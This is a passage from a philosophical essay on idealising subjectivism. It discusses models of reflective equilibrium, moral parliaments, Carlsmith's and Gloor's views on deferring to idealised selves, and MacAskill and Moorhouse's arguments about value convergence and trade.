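| Weight on account, systematicity and faithfulness | Pairs with the same result | Compatible at start | Compatible at end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35, 0.55, 0.10 | 34% | 18% | 57% |
| 0.55, 0.35, 0.10 | 27% | 7% | 31% |
| 0.46, 0.10, 0.44 | 15% | 13% | 23% |

Freivogel thinks that looking for systematic theories leads people to agree because few theories are both simple and wide in scope. This is probably the best evidence that reflection does more than preserve people's differences. But both people in a pair always had the same weights and arguments. Giovanni and Singer don't give simplicity the same weight, so we should expect pairs like them to agree less often.

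Freivogel also ran the model from all 2,186 possible starting points for each of 30 sets of arguments. Typically, about 870 starting points led to a full equilibrium, and there were only about 22 different results. So reflection ruled out most combinations of beliefs. But in all 30 cases, for every sentence, some people ended up accepting it and others rejecting it.

Baumgaertner and Lassiter got more pessimistic results from a different model, in which people consider cases one at a time. Each case has five features, each present or absent, and a principle consists of a central case and a limit on how far other cases may differ from it. A simulated person whose intuition conflicts with her principle can change the principle, suppress the intuition or put the case aside for later. The model has 128 possible equilibria, apart from accepting everything or rejecting everything.

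When ten simulated people started with different principles, they usually ended up in nearly ten different equilibria. They came close to agreeing only when they shared a great deal, including their starting principle, the order in which they considered cases and their way of handling conflicts. Having more intuitions generally made their results differ more, because each conflict gave them another chance to change a principle.

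Baumgaertner and Lassiter say their simplifications make it easier to reach equilibrium, so real people should find it harder to agree. That doesn't quite follow, because a simulated person never reconsiders a case once she has accepted or rejected it. This ensures she reaches an equilibrium of her own, but it also makes the effects of early accidents permanent, as in the simple model where Joan keeps whichever principle she meets first. People who could reconsider might undo some of the effects that led them to disagree.

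People do not talk to each other in either model. Freivogel thinks people who discovered they disagreed might revise their views further, and Baumgaertner and Lassiter suspect that real communities agree largely because their members interact. They may well be right, but the pressure on the Mormon Church was also a kind of interaction, so a subjectivist who relies on interaction to produce agreement has to decide which kinds of interaction to include in the idealisation.

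People might also agree on only some values. Rawls hoped that citizens with different moral outlooks could accept the same political principles, each for their own reasons. Lohse (2023), in *Overlapping consensus in pluralist societies*, adapted the formal model to study when this could happen. His results fit Rawls's demanding assumption about how closely each outlook must be connected to the shared principles, though he treats the results as a benchmark because the model is so idealised.

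### Three scenarios and a bet

MacAskill and Moorhouse distinguish three possibilities for what would happen under good conditions.

- **Almost no convergence:** beings with different preferences rarely come to share and act on the same values.
- **Human convergence:** humans generally converge with each other, but aliens and AIs generally don't converge with them.
- **Broad convergence:** a reasonably high fraction of humans, aliens and AIs converge.

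Many people believe in human convergence. MacAskill and Moorhouse think it is less plausible than the other two views, because shared human preferences are too weak to lead people to a very small target. Something stronger would have to bring them together, such as much better arguments for one view, or good experiences that convince whoever has them that they are good, and that would probably affect aliens and AIs too. This reasoning depends heavily on the target being small. If it is fairly large, human nature could be enough to guide humans to it, but would not guide aliens there.

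MacAskill and Moorhouse think it makes sense to act mostly as if broad convergence were true. They compare what you could achieve if there is broad convergence with what you could achieve if there is almost none. They therefore disagree that you should try to get as much power as you can in case there is almost no convergence and nobody else will promote your values.

Suppose people's values barely converge, you have a billionth of all power, and the future is on course to be worth a hundred-millionth of what it would be if you had all the power. If you spent your life becoming a hundred times more powerful, that fraction would rise to a millionth, a gain of about one part in a million.

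Now suppose there is broad convergence, humanity has an 80% chance of surviving, and the future will be worth 10% of its best if it does. Raising the chance of survival by one part in a hundred thousand would gain 0.00001 × 0.1, also one part in a million of the value of the best future. MacAskill and Moorhouse think a person who devoted her life to the problem could do better than that.

Your actions might achieve more if broad convergence is true, but the comparison isn't evidence that it is, so you still have to consider how likely it is. If you thought almost no convergence was a hundred times as likely, your work would have to achieve a hundred times as much under broad convergence to be equally worthwhile. The comparison also puts the future you would create with unlimited power on the same scale as the future that nearly everyone would favour after reflection. An idealising subjectivist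 may not value these two ideals equally.

MacAskill and Moorhouse have a second reason, which they call much more debatable. If there is broad convergence, MacAskill thinks he would care more about what happens, because he expects his reflective self would probably have strong preferences about the whole cosmos. If there is almost no convergence, he expects those preferences to be closer to common sense, so less would be at stake for him. Someone whose values already concern the whole cosmos might not find this persuasive.

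These arguments changed MacAskill's estimate of how good the future will be. In *What We Owe the Future*, he estimated that if humanity survives, the expected value of the future is less than 1% of what it could be. After encountering some of the essay's arguments he moved closer to 10%, and after analysing them further he settled on 5% to 10%. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill uses similar numbers to argue for working on the quality of the future. If humanity has an 80% chance of surviving, and a future in which it survives is worth 10% of the best possible one, then making survival certain would gain 0.2 × 0.1 = 2% of the best possible value, while making any surviving future as good as possible would gain 0.8 × 0.9 = 72%.

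The estimate is a judgement rather than a calculation, and it would be much higher on an easygoing view of what makes a future good. It rests mainly on the chance that only some people reach the right values and then bargain with the rest, which MacAskill and Moorhouse think is a more likely route to a mostly-great future than general agreement.

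## If the answers differ, what authority does the idealised self keep?

Like different people, one person's idealised selves can disagree, as egoist Joan and altruist Joan would. Joan could trust only the conclusions that all the acceptable procedures share, combine the procedures' results, treat her idealised selves as advisers without a final say, or bet that they would eventually agree.

### Keeping only what the procedures agree on

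Suppose Joan inherits some money and can spend it in four ways.

- P: buy malaria nets.
- Q: give it to the school in her home town.
- R: buy a boat and sail round the world.
- S: hand it all to a hypnotist.

She considers three procedures equally good. They rank four options, from best to worst, as PQRS, QPRS and PRQS. All three rank S last and P above R, which settles four of the six comparisons between pairs. The rankings differ on P and Q, and on Q and R.

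If "better relative to Joan" means better according to every acceptable procedure, she would make a mistake by buying the boat, since every procedure ranks the nets above it. But there is no fact about whether the nets are better than the school, so she can choose either without making a mistake. The resulting ranking has gaps, but it can't be circular, as Francene's preferences are. If every procedure puts P above R and R above S, every procedure also puts P above S.

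Carlsmith has some sympathy for this response. He doubts that many of his idealised selves would want to eat as many bricks as possible, so it would be a mistake for him to devote his life to it, even if those selves disagree about much else. Many useful ideas are vague in this way. Some people are bald, for example, although nobody can say exactly how few hairs make a person bald. He adds that he might reasonably prefer the world that any of these selves would create to the one he would create without more reflection.

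Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition applies a similar rule to disagreements between people. As Arbital describes it, the AI would act only to the extent that most people's extrapolated wishes agree. For example, nearly everyone might agree that they don't want to be turned into paperclips but disagree about the best pizza toppings.

Suppose Joan admits a fourth procedure, in which the hypnotist chooses her values, and it ranks the options SRQP. This reverses all four settled comparisons, and the other two were already open, so the procedures no longer agree on any comparison. Joan can probably exclude the hypnotist, because she firmly rejects him now and would still reject him if she knew more about him. The novel is harder to exclude. If egoist Joan ranks the options RQPS, all the procedures still put S last, but they no longer all rank the nets above the boat. Joan then learns only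 what she already knew, that she shouldn't give her money to a hypnotist.

She could ask for broad agreement instead of unanimity. If three quarters of the procedures are enough, adding the hypnotist to the original three changes nothing, because three of the four still agree. But then she has to count procedures, and it isn't clear whether two hypnotists with slightly different techniques count as one or two. If they count as two, only three of the five procedures put the nets above the boat, which is less than three quarters.

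Comparisons that most procedures agree on can also form a cycle. If four procedures rank the options PQRS, QRSP, RSPQ and SPQR, three of them put P above Q, three put Q above R, three put R above S, and three put S above P. With four options, Joan can rule out such cycles only by requiring more than three quarters of the procedures to agree. That settles fewer comparisons, and she still has to decide which procedures to include.

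### Averaging, voting and bargaining

Joan might also want an answer about the nets and the school. She could ask each of the three original selves how strongly it prefers each option and average their answers. Suppose they give these scores.

| | P | Q | R | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First self | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Second self | 35 | 50 | 10 | 0 |
| Third self | 10 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| Average | 18.3 | 20 | 6 | 0 |
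| Average if each self's top score is 10 | 9 | 6.7 | 3.3 | 0 |

The school wins on the original scores because the second self uses much larger numbers than the others. If Joan rescales the scores so that each self's favourite gets 10, the nets win. They also beat the school by two to one in a vote. The second self may really care five times as much, in which case rescaling ignores something important, or it may just use a bigger scale. Joan needs to know which is true before she can average the scores, and she can't learn this from the selves' rankings.

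People who are unsure which moral theory is true face a similar problem. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) gives the example of Kira, who is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She would enjoy the pie most and the curry least. She has some confidence in each of four moral views.

| Kira's confidence | View | What it permits |
|---|---|---|
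| 40% | Only human welfare matters | Pork pie |
| 30% | The welfare of pigs matters too, but clams' hardly does | Linguine |
| 10% | The welfare of all animals matters | Curry |
| 20% | Eating pork is always wrong | Linguine or curry |

If Kira follows the theory she finds most likely, she orders the pie. If she picks the meal most likely to be permissible, she orders the linguine, which has a 50% chance of being permissible. If she also considers how much is at stake on each view, she will probably order the curry, because missing a slightly nicer dinner matters much less than helping to kill an animal. But this requires comparing stakes across theories, and there is no widely accepted way to do that. A theory that treats an insect's death as just as bad as a person's could dominate her decisions even if she thinks it very unlikely.

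A moral parliament is meant to avoid these comparisons. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) introduced the idea as a metaphor that he admitted was "a bit under-determined". Each theory gets delegates in an imaginary parliament in proportion to the person's confidence in it, and the delegates bargain and vote. In Newberry and Ord's preferred version, the delegates believe that each option's chance of winning will equal its share of the vote. On that belief, even a small party can affect the result, so larger parties have a reason to offer it concessions. The delegates are deceived, because the option with the most votes always wins. Newberry and Ord think Kira's parliament would probably choose the curry, since none of the delegates strongly objects to it.

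Bargaining has an advantage over averaging because it can reach a compromise without comparing the idealised selves' scales of value. Suppose two of Joan's idealised selves have equal numbers of delegates. Option A is worth 10 to the first and 1 to the second, option B is worth 1 and 10, and a compromise is worth 7 to each. If each self votes for its favourite, both expect an even chance of A or B, which is worth 5.5 to each, so both prefer the compromise. Averaging picks the compromise only if a point on one scale is worth between half and twice as much as a point on the other. Bargaining doesn't always lead to a compromise, though. If the middle option were worth only 5 to each, both selves would prefer the even chance of A or B, unless they disliked risk.

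A parliament also needs rules, and these are further free parameters. The same hundred votes about Joan's life can support strangers, her family or herself, depending on how she counts them. Newberry and Ord accept that a parliament's decisions can form a cycle if it considers options two at a time. They note that settling everything in the person's life at once could avoid inconsistent decisions, but would be far too complicated. They also suspect that specifying the rules fully may be about as hard as working out the ideal form of government.

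It is also unclear how Joan should allocate the seats. Kira gives a theory 40 delegates out of a hundred because she thinks it has a 40% chance of being true. But an idealising subjectivist doesn't think there is one true idealised self that Joan has yet to identify. In *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*, Gloor makes a similar point about a person who can't choose between several defensible moral views. Her moral parliament wouldn't represent any factual uncertainty and would only be an ad hoc way of coping with her indecision.

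Luke Muehlhauser and Chris Williamson propose a parliament of idealised selves in *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*. They would extrapolate several versions of a person from different starting times and along different paths, then let some of them vote and trade. In the comments, Yudkowsky calls Bostrom's parliament the best model so far for dealing with many disagreeing selves. Another commenter asks why voting should settle value conflicts within a person when people don't accept it as the final answer to value conflicts with each other.

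The case for voting is weaker among one person's idealised selves than among different people. People deserve a vote partly because each has to live with the result. Joan's idealised selves are hypothetical, so she wrongs nobody by ignoring one. She may still want to consider several of them because she finds something attractive in each, but then the actual Joan is deciding how much each one counts.

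### Advisers instead of authorities

Carlsmith thinks the actual person should decide how much authority her idealised self has. His modest version of idealising subjectivism consists mostly of two observations. People can make mistakes about how to get what they already value, and they can choose how much authority to give to various procedures and hypothetical selves. On this view, what an idealised self would want is one more fact, and the actual person has to decide how to respond to it. A friend of Carlsmith's was distressed that his own idealised self might be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith replies that the friend could reject this self, even if every procedure led to it.

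He explains this by distinguishing passive from active ethics. People are passive when they treat every choice as an attempt to match some standard outside the choice. Realists try to match independent facts about value, and idealising subjectivists often try to match their idealised selves.

But someone has to set the standard. Suppose that Joe should do whatever he would do with full information, and that he now has full information. To find out what he should do, he has to ask what he would do in exactly his present situation. But he would try to do what he should, so he is back at his first question, and he will stay in this loop unless he simply makes a choice. Carlsmith thinks the same passivity leads people to imagine endless copies of themselves checking each other's reasoning. He notes that a theory based on desires may avoid the loop, because desires can arise without anyone choosing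 them.

Carlsmith takes the terms from the philosopher Ruth Chang, though he says his distinction may differ from hers. Chang (2021), in *What is it to be a Rational Agent?*, contrasts two views of rationality. On the usual one, which she calls the Passivist View, rational people recognise and respond to the reasons they have. On her Activist View, they also create some of their reasons.

Being good with numbers may be a reason to become an accountant because accountancy is a worthwhile career for people like you, or because you want to spend your days working with numbers. You can't create either of these reasons at will. For example, you couldn't make yourself want to eat a saucer of mud for its own sake, even for a million dollars. But Chang thinks you can make your talent a reason to become an accountant by committing yourself to its being one, much as you can give a made-up word a meaning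 by stipulating it. This reason applies only to you, so someone with the same talents and desires who makes no such commitment has less reason to become an accountant. In a later article, *Three Dogmas of Normativity*, Chang suggests that the passive view rests on the mistaken assumption that facts about what we have reason to do are basically like other facts.

Carlsmith has a thought experiment about using idealised selves without obeying them. He imagines a ghost version of himself that can travel anywhere in space and time, replay events and see how they would have gone differently. He trusts the ghost partly because it isn't much cleverer than he is and works alone, and he would be inclined to listen if it told him not to do something.

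He then lets the ghost copy itself, bring in other people, experiment with new kinds of mind and build a whole civilisation. If this ghost civilisation's conclusions defined what is valuable for him, he would have to specify exactly how it was set up, and very small differences in the setup might change them. If it only advises him, he can learn from several versions of it. He expects to trust the early ghosts a lot and later ones less, as they become harder to understand. Eventually there is nothing left to discover about whether they are still good relative to him, and he has to decide whether to follow them. This approach suits the choice between galaxy Joe's mirrors and the puppies, where Joe has run out of facts that could settle it.

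### Is a choice without a standard arbitrary?

Chang argues that the passive view is the one that makes life arbitrary. People often have good enough reasons to put themselves in any of several situations, such as choosing what to read or choosing how to help the poor. If an AI randomly picked one of these situations for each person at every moment, then on the passive view those people could still be living rationally. Chang thinks people should be able to explain how they live better than that, and that they can do so by creating reasons.

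However, she also says that creating a reason isn't guided by reasons. This seems to move the arbitrariness from the choice to the commitment. If Ines commits to the job in Lisbon, she gains a reason to go, but she had no more reason to commit to the job than to commit to staying with her father.

The objection is right that Ines could have chosen differently with equal justification. But people also call a choice arbitrary when it doesn't matter to the person choosing. Someone picking between two identical bales of hay would switch to the other one for a penny. Ines isn't indifferent in this way, since an extra €500 didn't settle her choice, and she would be appalled if someone suggested tossing a coin. Carlsmith thinks that choosing a career feels very different from choosing a bale of hay, even if neither choice has a right answer, though he doesn't have a full account of the difference.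 Subjectivists already hold that people's most basic values don't rest on anything further, so they can probably accept this kind of arbitrariness.

Carlsmith has more difficulty explaining how such a choice could be a mistake. He says that choices which create values are in a sense infallible, but admits that if he chose between the puppies and the mirrors, he would hope he wasn't making a giant mistake. If he already knows all the relevant facts, it isn't clear what he would be hoping for. He could worry that he will regret the choice or that it conflicts with other things he cares about, but he would still have to decide how much each of these matters.

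The slave-owner has this freedom too. If his abolitionist self is only an adviser, he can reject its advice and keep his slaves. Chang denies that people can justify murder by creating a reason for it, and she favours a view that combines created reasons with reasons that don't depend on what anyone wants. Carlsmith's subjectivist can't appeal to the second kind, so she can challenge the slave-owner's choice only by appealing to his own attitudes, some of which he has chosen to stand by.

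### Betting that the procedures converge

Some people would prefer to keep deferring to their idealised selves, hoping that most procedures lead to the same values. The evidence for this convergence is weak, but they could argue that it makes sense to bet on it anyway.

1. If the procedures converge, a person who ignores reflection may miss what is really valuable relative to her.
2. If they don't converge, all the results are equally good, so she loses nothing by following one of them.
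3. She should therefore follow reflection, even if she doubts that the procedures converge.

Gloor rejects the second step for people who already have firm convictions. He makes much the same argument in *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated* about people who act as if moral realism were true, in case it is. He compares complete moral views to mountains. Someone who sees several mountains and isn't drawn to any of them can keep exploring without losing anything. But if no single mountain is right for everyone, someone who sees the same mountains and is already committed to one loses something by giving it up.

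Gloor also compares committing to a moral view with athletic training. Someone can train to be as fit as a marathon runner while knowing that sprinters have an equally good claim to be fit. She doesn't have to wait until everyone agrees on what fitness is. He thinks people commit to a moral view because certain features of it appeal to them, and those features appeal to them just as much if other people prefer a different view. He concludes that a person can weigh what she could gain if there is a single answer against what she could lose if there isn't, because they are the same kind of thing.

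Suppose Joan thinks there is a 10% chance that the procedures converge on values better than her present ones, and a 90% chance that following reflection would just replace her convictions with different ones. If she has no convictions to lose, following reflection is worth the risk. Otherwise, it is worth the risk only if the possible gain is more than nine times as great as the possible loss. She can also follow reflection on some questions and not others. For example, she might accept any conclusion it leads to about population ethics but refuse to become an egoist.

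This is a good reply to the claim that nothing is lost, but the slave-owner has firm convictions as well. The reply implies that he too has something to lose by reflecting, when everyone else has excellent reasons to want him to reflect. Gloor does allow that people can be wrong about the mountains, because there is always some fog, and what look like several hills may be the edge of one huge mountain. But someone who is very sure of his view will probably not think there is much fog.

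Gloor also describes what happens to people who lose the bet. A person's values are under-defined if even all the facts about her beliefs and psychology would not determine a single set of values as hers. She might still feel undecided after reflecting, or she might become confident of different values each time she reflects, because of subtle differences in the process. In the second case, she may never find out that her values are under-defined, because each time she feels that she has found the answer. Joan is in this position if she is equally willing to accept procedures with and without the novel.

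Gloor doesn't think under-defined values are always a problem. Many of the missing details would never affect what a person does, and she may be happy to leave some questions open. Under-defined values become a problem when she would have reflected differently if she had understood her situation. For example, a woman might avoid forming moral convictions because she believes that reflection will eventually reveal the correct ones. If she learned that there may be no correct ones, she might want to commit to something earlier. Even if she still prefers to defer to reflection, Gloor thinks she is choosing to be someone who trusts the procedure more than her own moral intuitions.

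### Trading with people who want something else

People whose idealised values differ may still be able to give each other most of what they want. In their Forethought essay, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine that most people want something like the common-sense utopia, while a small group wants as much welfare as possible. The majority could have the Milky Way, and the small group could have all the other galaxies that humanity can reach. Each side would get nearly everything it cares about without changing its mind.

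People can also trade without dividing things up. If one group values only bliss and another mainly values wisdom, they could create beings who are both very blissful and very wise. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect advanced AI to make such deals easier by finding them and enabling unbreakable contracts. A minority with the right values could then achieve a lot without persuading everyone else.

Trade works less well if both sides always want more. Suppose two groups each think that twice as many galaxies would be twice as good, and they want to fill them with different things. Each group would lose as much by giving up one galaxy as it would gain by getting another, so a group that starts with 1% of the galaxies may end up with little more than 1% of what it wants. Having similar values doesn't necessarily help. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that two people who worship different gods may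 have less to offer each other than either could offer an environmentalist. Joan and Giovanni have this problem if both want to fill the galaxies with pleasure but disagree about whether serenity or excitement is better.

Threats could do more damage. Someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to mistreat huge numbers of them unless people who do care hand over their resources. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that even a small share of resources spent on carrying out threats could destroy most of the future's value, on views that give more weight to bad things than to good ones. They think that if people could prevent such threats, trade would fail to produce a mostly-great future only on views where value always grows in proportion to resources.

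The result also depends on who takes part, on what terms, and when. If a few people hold all the power, there may be nobody to bargain for the best values. A majority could also ban whatever a minority cares about most. Slave-owners could make excellent trades with each other while their slaves had nothing to offer. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that many people would be easy to satisfy now, because a modest amount of wealth would meet most of their needs. Once they are extremely rich, they may want ever more of whatever is left.

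These deals raise a further problem for idealising subjectivists, because actual people make them, not their idealised selves. Joan might sign an unbreakable contract as an altruist and then become an egoist after more reflection. Or she might read the novel too soon, sign as an egoist, and later find replies to it that would have kept her an altruist. If she waits until she has finished reflecting, other people may already have divided up the galaxies.
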